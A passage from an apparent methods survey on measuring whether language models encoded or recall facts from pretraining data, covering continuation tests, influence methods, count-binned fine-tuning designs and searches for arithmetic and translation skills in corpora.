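Researchers can also test whether a model has encoded a fact by looking only at its output. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the model the text that comes before a fact in a Wikipedia article and check whether it can supply the missing name. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right, either when the model continues the passage or when it answers a question placed after the passage. They count the fact as known if the model passes the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage. Two of these questions ask for the name that comes later in the text, and the other two are reversed, so the answer is the name that comes first.

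GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% without step-by-step reasoning, and still failed to recall 11 to 12% with it.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that independently passed each task and question 90% of the time would appear to encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. In a more even comparison, where GPT-5 was asked only in the direction of the original text, it still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

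Rare facts had a much larger disadvantage in recall than in encoding, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

The results are different for models of the size that researchers can usually study. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, failed to encode or infer 23% of the facts, and the smallest, with 1 billion, failed on 85%. Gemma 3 is not fully open, but if OLMo 2 and Pythia behave similarly, a wrong answer from one of their smaller models is more likely to mean that the fact was never encoded.

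Step-by-step reasoning helped models built for reasoning recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Ye and colleagues saw no such improvement in OLMo 2. On questions about entities that appear once in the corpus, reasoning slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, from 53.6% to 50.3%. This may be because OLMo 2 had no comparable training for reasoning, or because the questions listed the answer options and so required less recall.

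The format of the question also affects the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the name. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The asymmetry in OLMo 2's yes-or-no answers may therefore come partly from a bias toward saying yes, which choosing among names removes.

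### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give the model even less help. They start its response with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. In 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers to English quiz questions, counting only answers with at least two tokens. A random first token made the models less accurate.

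The cue also reveals part of the answer. If the cue is "Si", the first token of Cecco's birthplace, a model that has encoded only that he was Tuscan could easily complete it to "Siena". Sok and colleagues therefore do not treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had encoded the fact.

They also checked whether the model could find the answer by reasoning, without the cue. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 reasoned attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This overlap is consistent with stored knowledge, but easily guessed answers would also tend to be corrected by both the cue and reasoning.

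The study's best control tests each question with the start of its correct answer and with the start of another question's answer. Both answers are of the same type, such as places, and the model assigned the two starts about equal probability beforehand. A model with no relevant knowledge should continue both with equal confidence. Four models were more confident after the correct start in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

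The effect is real on average but too small to diagnose a single fact. Partial knowledge could also contribute, because "Si" fits a Tuscan poet better than the first letters of a Japanese place name would. Matching the initial probabilities reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Of these tests, prompting with the original passage combines most naturally with a corpus search. When the search finds a page that gives Cecco's birthplace, the researcher can cut the text off just before "Siena" and ask the base model to continue. A correct completion is evidence of encoding if the preceding text does not give the answer away. To check this, the researcher can replace Cecco's name with an invented poet's. If the model still writes "Siena", it is probably guessing from the context.

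### Which documents affect the answer

When a model answers correctly, the pages that state the fact may not be what led to the answer. *Influence methods* try to estimate how much each training document affected the answer. Ideally, one would retrain the model without a document and measure how much less likely the answer became. Doing this for billions of documents would take far too much computation, so the methods estimate the change from a single trained model.

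Most of them use the *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter that shows how small changes to the parameters would alter the loss on a piece of text. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document should also make the answer more likely. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculate this for every document in a corpus. Their method, TrackStar, scores a document z for an answer q by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

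I(z, q) = g(z) · g(q) / (|g(z)| |g(q)|)

Here g is the gradient after several corrections and compression to 65,536 numbers. One correction reduces the weight of whatever all the questions have in common, so that the method does not just find text that resembles the question's template. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps long, irrelevant documents from dominating the results.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" applies TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of C4, the corpus it was trained on. For 5,415 facts, the paper compares the passages TrackStar retrieves with those retrieved by BM25, a keyword ranking method. A language model judges whether each passage states the fact. A passage's effect is measured as the change in the probability of the right answer after the finished model is trained on that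 passage for one more step.

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338 for TrackStar. But training on TrackStar's top ten passages, one at a time, raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

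Many of the influential passages support the answer indirectly. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. That passage may have helped the model link the name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages seem to be noise, such as a podcast listing for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

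As the models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on text that states a fact and less on general associations.

The comparison of effects somewhat favours TrackStar, because the extra training step measures almost exactly what a gradient predicts. That step also measures a document's effect only at the end of training. If a model learned Dante's birthplace early, another biography will barely change its answer, so even the biographies that taught it the fact will show little influence. Chang and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

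A low influence score does not show that a model learned nothing from a page, and a page that states a fact may not be where the model learned it. Retraining without the relevant pages, as Kandpal and colleagues did, tests their effect directly. A researcher who can retrain only a small model would have to assume that the result holds for larger ones.

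## Relating counts to fine-tuned performance

To find out whether fine-tuning elicited knowledge or added it, a researcher can check whether accuracy improves mostly on facts that the pretraining text states. A single corrected answer is not enough evidence, because it may be a lucky guess. This could be true if the base model outputs Florence as Cecco Angiolieri's birthplace and the fine-tuned model outputs Siena, even if three pages of the corpus give his birthplace. With thousands of facts, the researcher can compare the gain in accuracy on facts that many pages state with the gain on facts for which the search found no page.

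### The design

1. Collect several thousand facts of a few kinds, such as birthplaces, and count the documents that state each one. The counts have to cover every training stage the starting model has been through.
2. Divide the facts into a fine-tuning set and a test set, with no fact in both.
3. Measure the base model's accuracy on the test set.
4. Fine-tune the model on the fine-tuning set, then ask it the same test questions.
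5. Group the test questions by document count and compare the gain in each group.

The facts in the test set are *held out*, meaning the fine-tuning examples do not contain them. If fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has, it should produce almost no gain on facts that never appear in the pretraining text, and a larger gain on facts that appear often, because the model is more likely to have encoded those.

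The gain may shrink again for the most common facts, because the base model already answers many of them correctly. A fairer measure is the share of the base model's errors that fine-tuning corrects:

share corrected = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is 5 points, but it halves the number of errors. Both figures are net, because fine-tuning also makes some right answers wrong, so it helps to report how many answers changed in each direction.

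Held-out facts are not in the fine-tuning data, so testing on them cannot show whether the model learned new facts during fine-tuning. To measure that, the researcher can ask reworded questions about facts that are in the fine-tuning data but that the search did not find in the pretraining text.

### Three other explanations

Fine-tuning can produce a gain that grows with the document count without improving recall, for example by teaching the model the answer format. A base model may respond to a plain question with another question, which is marked wrong even if the model has learned the answer. Correcting this helps most with common facts, because the model has learned more of them. This is elicitation only in the weakest sense, since a few examples in the prompt would have the same effect. An evaluation can control for it by including examples in the base model's prompt, accepting the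 right answer anywhere in its response, and measuring the gain from that higher baseline.

Fine-tuning may also teach the model which answers are common. After seeing a thousand birthplaces, for example, it may guess Florence more often for Italian poets. Since well-documented facts tend to have common answers, these guesses could make accuracy rise with the counts even when the model didn't learn the facts in pretraining. To rule this out, the researcher can look separately at test questions whose answers never occur as answers in the fine-tuning set.

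Finally, the fine-tuning and test sets may overlap in ways that a simple comparison of questions misses. For instance, a fine-tuning example that asks which poet from Siena quarrelled in verse with Dante reveals Cecco's birthplace. Overlap can raise accuracy greatly. When Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on invented facts, it answered every simple question about them correctly. Famous people are also more likely to appear in both sets, so the gain from overlap would also rise with the pretraining count. The remedy is to divide the facts between the two sets by person, then search the fine-tuning data for every name in the test set and read the matches. This is practical because fine-tuning sets are small.

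### An invented example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes OLMo 2 on questions about birthplaces and tests it on 5,000 people, 1,000 in each group, none of whom appear in the fine-tuning data. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Documents stating the fact | Base model, plain question | Base model, examples in prompt | Fine-tuned model | Gain over prompted base model | Share of errors corrected | Gain when the answer is not in the fine-tuning set |
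|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1% | 4% | 6% | 2 points | 2% | 0 points |
| 1–9 | 3% | 9% | 13% | 4 points | 4% | 2 points |
| 10–99 | 8% | 22% | 33% | 11 points | 14% | 8 points |
| 100–999 | 18% | 42% | 56% | 14 points | 24% | 11 points |
| 1,000 or more | 35% | 66% | 75% | 9 points | 26% | 8 points |

Across all five groups, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 13% to 36.6%, a gain of 23.6 points. The prompt alone raises it to 28.6%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain needs no change to the model's parameters. The researcher has to explain the remaining 8 points.

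That remaining gain depends strongly on the count. It is 2 points where the search found no documents, 14 points in the group with 100 to 999, and 9 points in the top group. The gain is smaller in the top group only because fewer errors are left to correct there, and the share corrected is slightly higher than in the 100 to 999 group.

The sampling error is small enough to trust this difference. Suppose that in the group with 100 to 999 documents, 190 answers changed from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. With b changes in one direction, c in the other and n questions, the standard error of the gain is

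SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which is about 1.5 points here, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11 to 17 points. If the corresponding changes in the group with no documents are 35 and 15, its interval is roughly 1 to 3 points.

The last column covers only questions whose answers the model did not see in fine-tuning. The 2-point gain in the first row disappears there, so it probably came from guessing common cities. Most of the gain in the lower rows remains.

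The researcher can conclude that fine-tuning elicited stored knowledge about facts with at least ten documents. For facts with one to nine, the gain is too small to say much. This conclusion applies to groups of facts, and some of the 190 corrected answers in the group with 100 to 999 documents will still be guesses. Where the search found no documents, fine-tuning corrected 35 of the 960 wrong answers, or 3.6%. At that rate, guessing would correct about 21 of the 580 wrong answers in the group with 100 to 999 documents. The remaining corrections, roughly 170, probably reflect elicitation, although the researcher cannot tell which ones they are.

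If the gain had been the same in every row, guessing would be the more likely explanation, but inaccurate counts could also produce that result. A search that missed half of the facts would put many well-documented facts in the first row and make the groups look alike.

### Counts from the Pile before and after fine-tuning

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use a similar design. They tested GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models on facts from 41 relations, written as sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Canada is …". They fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts and tested them on the other 30%. For each fact, they counted the documents in the Pile, which the models had trained on, that mention both the subject and the answer.

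Fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially, but the models still did worse, as they had before fine-tuning, when the answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mention the subject. This is expected if fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has, since it could not then bring out facts that the model barely encoded. However, the graphs show accuracy before and after fine-tuning separately and do not give the gain at each level of exposure.

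The size of the gain is also uncertain because the inputs differed. The base models received each sentence only up to the missing word, while the fine-tuned models also received any words after it, which could have helped them.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning came from learning what kind of word to answer with. The base models did much better when Kang and Choi restricted their choices to words that correctly answer some question in the set. After fine-tuning, this restriction made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned it. A fairer baseline would be the base model with the same restriction.

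To check for guessing, they wrote a simple rule that considers all the answers for a relation and picks the one that shares the most documents with the subject. It was right about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J. A model could therefore have high accuracy that closely follows the counts without knowing how the subject and the answer are connected.

In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, it said that Tim Mitchell was born in London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, when the right answer was Detroit, which appears with it in 19. The share of such errors was much higher when the right answer ranked low by co-occurrence, partly because a low-ranking answer has many more words above it.

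The results on the fine-tuning set itself reflect new learning. All but the smallest model could reproduce most of the facts from it, but they did worse on facts that were rare in the Pile. Kang and Choi then fine-tuned the models without the high-count facts. The models learned the rare facts in the fine-tuning set but did not get much better at recalling other rare facts, most likely because they had never encoded most of those, so fine-tuning had little to elicit.

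### Fine-tuning items compared with OLMo 2's corpus

Researchers can also use the corpus to examine the examples that models fail to learn during fine-tuning. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on their fine-tuning data. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the items, with a variation of 2.1 points.

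This figure depends heavily on the test. Xue and colleagues turned each item into a multiple-choice question and called it unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than 20% of its attempts. With five attempts, that means the model was never right. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random would have a 76% chance of being right at least once, so the test could miss many unlearned items. It could also count learned items as unlearned, since a model trained to write full answers may do badly at choosing a letter.

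They attribute 18.7% of the failures to gaps in the base model's knowledge, which they identify from its wrong answers before fine-tuning. The other four causes they list are conflicts with what the base model learned in pretraining, contradictions within the fine-tuning data, forgetting of earlier examples, and too little training. The five shares add up to only 78%.

In an appendix, Xue and colleagues compare 35,000 fine-tuning items with the pretraining text of OLMo 2. For each dataset, they chose keywords for its main themes and retrieved the 100,000 best-matching snippets from the corpus. They then used an embedding model to find the snippets closest to each item, and a GPT model to check whether those snippets contained the same knowledge and whether they contradicted the item.

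| Type of fine-tuning data | Items | Judged absent from the corpus | Judged to conflict with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 9,500 | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| General ability | 10,000 | 18.6% | 13.8% |
| Multilingual knowledge | 7,500 | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| All | 35,000 | 19.3% | 14.5% |

Xue and colleagues call the third column a rate of "non-existence", but the retrieval is far too narrow to show more than that this search did not find the items. If a snippet has 500 tokens, 100,000 snippets hold 50 million tokens, which is 0.001% of a 5-trillion-token corpus. The keywords also describe the dataset rather than the individual item, so a search for the themes of a dataset on Italian literature could easily return 100,000 snippets without any about Cecco.

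The judge is a second source of error, and Xue and colleagues do not report checking it against human readers. If it wrongly rejected the matching passages for one item in five, the rate would be about 20% even if the corpus contained everything. It is also unclear which text they searched. They describe OLMo 2's corpus as Dolma, with 5 trillion tokens, but the model's pretraining mix is a different collection, OLMo-mix-1124.

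The reported rates are inconsistent too. The first table lists 16.5% of the multilingual data as absent and the second lists 23.1%, but the discussion cites 23.1% as if it came from the first table.

Even accurate rates would not show that missing knowledge causes fine-tuning to fail, because Xue and colleagues do not report whether the absent items were the ones the model failed to learn. With 19.3% of items absent and 15.3% unlearned, the two groups could overlap almost completely or not at all. Testing the link requires comparing how often the model fails to learn items found in the corpus with how often it fails to learn items not found there.

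Their experiments with extra training are better evidence that background knowledge matters. On medical questions about gaps in the base model's knowledge, increasing fine-tuning from two passes through the data to ten raised the share learned from 65.3% to only 66.8%. When they first continued pretraining on documents about the missing topics, the share rose to 82.1%. They avoided copying the fine-tuning items into those documents, but a page about the same subject could still state the answer, so part of the gain may come from the model learning answers during the extra pretraining.

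### Fine-tuning on common and rare facts

The facts chosen for fine-tuning can affect how well a model recalls other facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this first in a simulation, where the researchers controlled exactly how often the model saw each fact. They pretrained a small model on invented facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an answer, with some subjects much more frequent than others. For fine-tuning, they replaced the relation with a new symbol, so the model had to learn that the symbol stood for a relation it had seen in pretraining.

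Fine-tuning on the facts that were most frequent in the pretraining data gave about 10% better accuracy on held-out facts than fine-tuning on the least frequent ones. The model had memorized all the facts in their original form, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. The gap shrank with more pretraining and grew when the frequencies were more uneven.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this as a competition between recall and guessing. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person or ignore the name and give a common occupation such as actor. If it has stored the fine-tuning facts only weakly, the name does little to help predict the answers. Fine-tuning then makes the model attend less to names in general, including the names of people whose facts it has stored well.

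They prove a version of this for a very simple model with a single layer. Its *fact salience*, which measures how strongly it has stored the answer a for subject s, is

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that stores the associations. The model answers wrongly if the share of its attention on the subject is at or below d/S, where d is a constant. If d is 1, a fact with a salience of 2 needs more than half of the attention, while a fact with a salience of 20 needs only a little over 5%. Ghosal and colleagues also show that under certain conditions, salience grows at least in proportion to the number of times the fact appears in pretraining. Rare facts are therefore the first that the model stops expressing, even though W still holds them.

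Their test on a real model controls well for guessing. They took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations, keeping only those with the most common answer in each category (the USA, soccer and actor). They fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the half of these questions with the more popular subjects, and another copy on the other half. They then tested both copies on questions with other answers, so repeating an answer from fine-tuning was always wrong.

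The base model scored 20.1%, the copy trained on less popular subjects 37.4%, and the copy trained on popular subjects 44.5%. The fine-tuning data did not contain the test facts or their answers, so the gains of 17 and 24 points are strong evidence of elicitation in a broad sense. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, because the base model had no examples in its prompt. The 7-point difference between the two copies is harder to explain by format, since both had learned the same one. This difference was also largest on less popular test questions, where the theory predicts the most harm from training on less popular subjects.

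These popularity figures come from Wikipedia and are only a proxy for exposure. For a test on history questions, Ghosal and colleagues instead used the base model's loss as the proxy. Neither measure counts the training documents that state a fact.

In the count-binned design, a poor choice of fine-tuning facts can hide knowledge the model has. A researcher who fine-tunes only on obscure poets may see little gain on the test set and wrongly conclude that the model learned nothing about them in pretraining. It is safer to include facts from every count group and to report how many come from each.

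### Known and unknown facts

Other studies classify facts by whether the base model can already answer questions about them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S. They used ten prompts with different examples, and took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classified a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, and divided the rest into three levels of knowledge.

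The model learned the unknown facts in the fine-tuning set much more slowly than the known ones. While it had learned only a few of them, they did almost no harm. As it learned more, its accuracy on held-out questions fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarize this with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half of the set is unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned the unknown half as well. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The pattern was similar for kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning set, but the effects of K and U were both less than half as large.

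Learning new facts also reduced the model's recall of facts it could already recall reliably. After a few passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of test questions about the best-known facts correctly, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8%. A researcher who trains for too long may therefore measure a loss in accuracy when a shorter run would have shown a gain.

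Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning did little for held-out facts in the unknown category, with the model answering at most 3.2% correctly whichever examples they trained it on. With a natural mix of examples and early stopping, it correctly answered 98% of the best-known facts, 67.6% and 14.1% of those at the next two levels of familiarity, and 1.8% of the unknown ones.

### Why the model's answers cannot replace counts

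Those four percentages look like the results of a count-binned study, but they do not show where the knowledge came from. The categories are based on the base model's answers, and the outcome is the fine-tuned model's answers to the same questions. That a model tends to keep answering what it could already answer is almost guaranteed. As evidence that pretraining text supplied the knowledge, this is circular. (Gekhman and colleagues mainly wanted to know how different fine-tuning examples affect accuracy, and the circularity does not undermine that comparison.)

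The categories can also be wrong in both directions. A fact may appear in the corpus hundreds of times and still count as unknown because the model has encoded it without expressing it. A lucky guess can make an unfamiliar fact look known. If a model answered "Siena" for Cecco in 1% of independent attempts, it would have an 82% chance of giving that answer at least once in 170 attempts. PaLM 2's training text is not public, so outsiders cannot check for either kind of error.

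Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, also inferred what a model knows from its answers, but they added a test after fine-tuning. They counted a fact as known if the base model answered correctly with at least one prompt, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on known facts and another on unknown facts. On held-out questions from the EntityQuestions dataset, the copy trained on known facts scored 40.3% and the other scored 28.3%.

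When Gong and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the scores rose to 43.5% and 41.6%, and the gap between them shrank from 12 points to 2. The copy trained on unknown facts had evidently kept much of the knowledge that its earlier answers hadn't shown. They tried three sets of examples and used the one that worked best for that copy, which tends to make the gap smaller but is unlikely to account for a 10-point change.

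The recovery does not occur on every task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, better prompts widened the gap from about 3 points to 13. Still, the EntityQuestions result is a good reason to test the fine-tuned model with examples in the prompt before concluding that fine-tuning erased a fact or that the model never had it.

Answers and counts are more useful together. With OLMo 2, a researcher could ask the base model each question 170 times and also count the documents that state the fact. Facts that appear in many documents but that the model never gives would be the best candidates for hidden knowledge. If fine-tuning on other facts then brought out more of these than of equally unknown facts that appear in no documents, the researcher's definition of "unknown" could not explain the difference.

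### Applying the design to weak-to-strong training

None of these five studies trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, but the same design would suit that setting. A researcher could fine-tune the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on correct answers, have it label a second set of facts, and fine-tune the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on those labels, holding out a third set for testing. The same counts would serve both models.

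The most informative test questions are those the small model gets wrong. If the large model answers them correctly after training on the small model's labels, mainly for facts that many documents state, then those labels probably elicited knowledge from pretraining. The comparison should include the large model's score when prompted with correctly answered examples, since prompting alone may produce most of the gain.

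Performance gap recovered, calculated for each count group, would be unreliable for rare facts. If the small model scores 2% and the ceiling is 4%, a one-percentage-point change in the student's accuracy changes the result by 0.5. The share of errors corrected is more stable.

Training on the weak labels could also hide some of the large model's knowledge. Many of the small model's answers about rare facts will be wrong, and the large model can fit them only by learning falsehoods or by copying the small model's guesses. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, long training on unfamiliar facts reduced recall even though the facts were true. Testing the large model after each pass through the data would show whether it first improves and then gets worse as it learns the errors.

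## Searching for skills rather than facts

A search for a fact looks for two names together, but a skill has no such pair. For example, the answer to "What is the slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (5, 12)?" is 3, because the line rises by 9 over a horizontal distance of 3. The digit 3 occurs in a huge number of documents, so finding it near the word "slope" is very weak evidence that a document teaches how to calculate a slope. A model could also answer correctly even if no document mentioned these two points.

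A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning elicited this skill first has to decide what would count as exposure to it. There are at least four possibilities:

| Form of presence | What the corpus would contain |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | Slope problems with their solutions, usually with other numbers |
| The procedure | The formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), an explanation in words, or a program that calculates it |
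| Component skills | Subtraction and division of small numbers, and points written as pairs of coordinates |
| Related patterns | The same calculation under another name, such as a car's speed worked out from two times and two distances |

A corpus may contain one of these without the others, and each requires a different search.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic in 2020, its researchers looked for worked examples. They argued that the model had probably not memorized its answers, because sums written out in the same form as the test questions were rare in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted something much simpler, which was how often each number occurs in the Pile. They then asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number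 below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. Their measure is the *performance gap*:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved questions in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication questions right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points, and 88.2% of the addition questions, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps were wider, reaching 89.9 points for multiplication, when Razeghi and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the first number appears within five words of the answer, as when 24 appears near 432.

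The difference may arise because the frequent numbers are easier to multiply by, and Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes it. The test used about a hundred different numbers as the first number in each multiplication, so the most frequent tenth contains only about ten, probably including 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Comparing numbers of similar size is fairer. GPT-J's accuracy with 24 and with 23 differed by more than 20 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the model had simply learned to multiply.

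The counts are also weak evidence of whether a model could learn multiplication from the Pile. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times, presumably mostly in dates, prices and page numbers. A search for worked examples would look for 24, 18 and 432 together and check which matches are multiplications.

The variant most relevant to elicitation replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer from the examples in the prompt that it should add. With two examples, GPT-J got 7.8% of the questions right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 18.1 points. With 16 examples, it got 26.2% right and the gap was 38.5 points, so the extra examples helped most with common numbers. This would be expected if the examples drew out a skill that the model had learned unevenly in pretraining, although the same pattern would appear if sums with common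 numbers were easier.

Given 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly, so there was no gap. That conversion only requires adding a zero. Converting years to months was harder. With 16 examples, the model got 56.7% right, and the gap was 58.7 points.

### Translation and accidental examples

Worked examples of translation are easier to recognize because each pairs a sentence with its equivalent in another language. Google's PaLM could translate although its developers had not deliberately given it translation data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for examples that had entered PaLM's training text by accident.

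A program labelled the language of each token in PaLM's training data and picked out passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. An embedding model then compared the sentences in these passages to find pairs with the same meaning. About 1.4% of the passages in the training data were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. These translations amounted to more than 30 million sentence pairs, with at least thousands for every language.

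The second step was necessary because pages with text in two languages often contain no translations. Briakou and colleagues read 100 passages labelled as English and French. Only 20 contained translations, and another 20 contained text related in meaning but not translated. Most of the others quoted foreign names and titles, switched languages in conversation, or had unrelated text in the two languages. A count of bilingual pages would therefore have overstated the number of worked examples of translation about fivefold. The count of sentence pairs is too low, because the method misses translated words and phrases, and translations between two languages other than English.

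Across languages, the number of passages with translations correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of passages in that language alone, so it is hard to tell from comparing languages which of the two improves translation. If PaLM translates French better than Nepali, the cause could be the larger number of translated sentences or the larger amount of French.

Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translated sentence pairs they had found. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many n-grams a translation shares with a reference. Models with 1 billion parameters trained without the pairs scored an average of 7.4 points lower when translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt, and 5.9 points lower with five examples. At 8 billion parameters, the drop was 2 to 3 points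 in several of the tests.

The accidental examples helped, but they cannot explain all of the translation ability, at least in the larger of these models. Some of the rest may come from translations the search missed. Nobody retrained the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM without the translation pairs, so how much they matter at that size is unknown.

The search also led to a better prompt. Translation prompts usually put the English name of the language before the text, as in "French:". Briakou and colleagues noticed that many translations in the corpus instead used the language's own name, as in "Français:". Switching to this form improved PaLM's translations out of English by about 14 points on average, on a 100-point scale that compares short character sequences. Most of the improvement came from PaLM answering in the right language more often, 97% of the time with the new prompt and 69%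 with the old one. With five examples in the prompt, the two forms did equally well.

This is a clear case of elicitation, because a few words in the prompt brought out a skill without any further training. It also shows a practical use for a skill search. If the search shows that the corpus usually presents a task in a particular form, researchers should use that form in the base model's prompt before measuring how much fine-tuning adds.

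### Matching phrases from questions and answers

PaLM's training text is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat that search. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works on public corpora and applies to several kinds of task. The paper mainly uses it with Pythia and the Pile, and also tests OLMo with Dolma.

Their method starts from a set of solved tasks. It takes every n-gram from each question and every n-gram from its answer, and keeps the pairs with similar embeddings. For translation, one pair might be "the red house" and "la maison rouge". The resulting list is called a *task-gram table*. The next step is to count documents in the corpus:

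P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

If "the red house" occurs 10,000 times and 50 documents contain both phrases, the value is 0.005. Wang and colleagues measure *distributional memorization* as the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities that the model assigns to the same answer phrases. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign higher probabilities to answer phrases that appear more often in the same documents as their question phrases.

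They counted the pairs with WIMBD because infini-gram's estimates sometimes missed rare pairs.

The measure gave different results for recall and reasoning:

- **TriviaQA (quiz questions).** The correlation reached more than 0.35 and rose with model size.
- **MMLU (exam questions).** With three-word phrases, the correlation was above 0.25 for subjects that mainly need knowledge and lower for those that need reasoning. It fell as the models grew.
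- **GSM8K (school mathematics problems).** Neither Pythia nor OLMo showed a significant correlation.
- **Translation from six European languages.** Pythia showed no significant correlation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization for factual questions and on generalization for translation and reasoning. The result for quiz questions is convincing and agrees with the studies that count pairs of entities. For the Dante question, the method would count documents that contain both "the poet Dante" and "Florence", which is much the same search as in those studies.

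The other half of the conclusion is weaker, because a missing correlation can have several causes. Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little reasoning skill to explain. Matching phrases may also be a poor way to find examples of arithmetic, in which case the correlation would be low even for a model that had memorized every solution. Wang and colleagues offer further evidence of generalization in translation by showing that larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. But they report the number of such pairs, not the share, and a model that translates more text correctly will produce more pairs of every kind.

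Accuracy rose with the number of matching pairs on all four tasks, at least in the larger models. The translation trend is based on only six languages, and the correlation in PaLM's corpus suggests that the languages with more translated phrases also had more text overall.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instruction at the start of the prompt so that its phrases were either common or rare in the pretraining corpus. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo got 36.4% right with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare wording. For its instruction-tuned version, the scores were 29% and 10%. On GSM8K, the rare wording did better, but never by more than 1.6 points. They tested only one prompt of each kind, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

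### Documents that show the procedure

A search for matching phrases can find worked examples but may miss an explanation of the method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence estimates instead of a text search to find out which kind of text matters for reasoning. They ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data of two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, by how much each appeared to raise the probability of the model's response. They did this for 40 factual questions per model and 40 mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple equations.

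They then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential passages:

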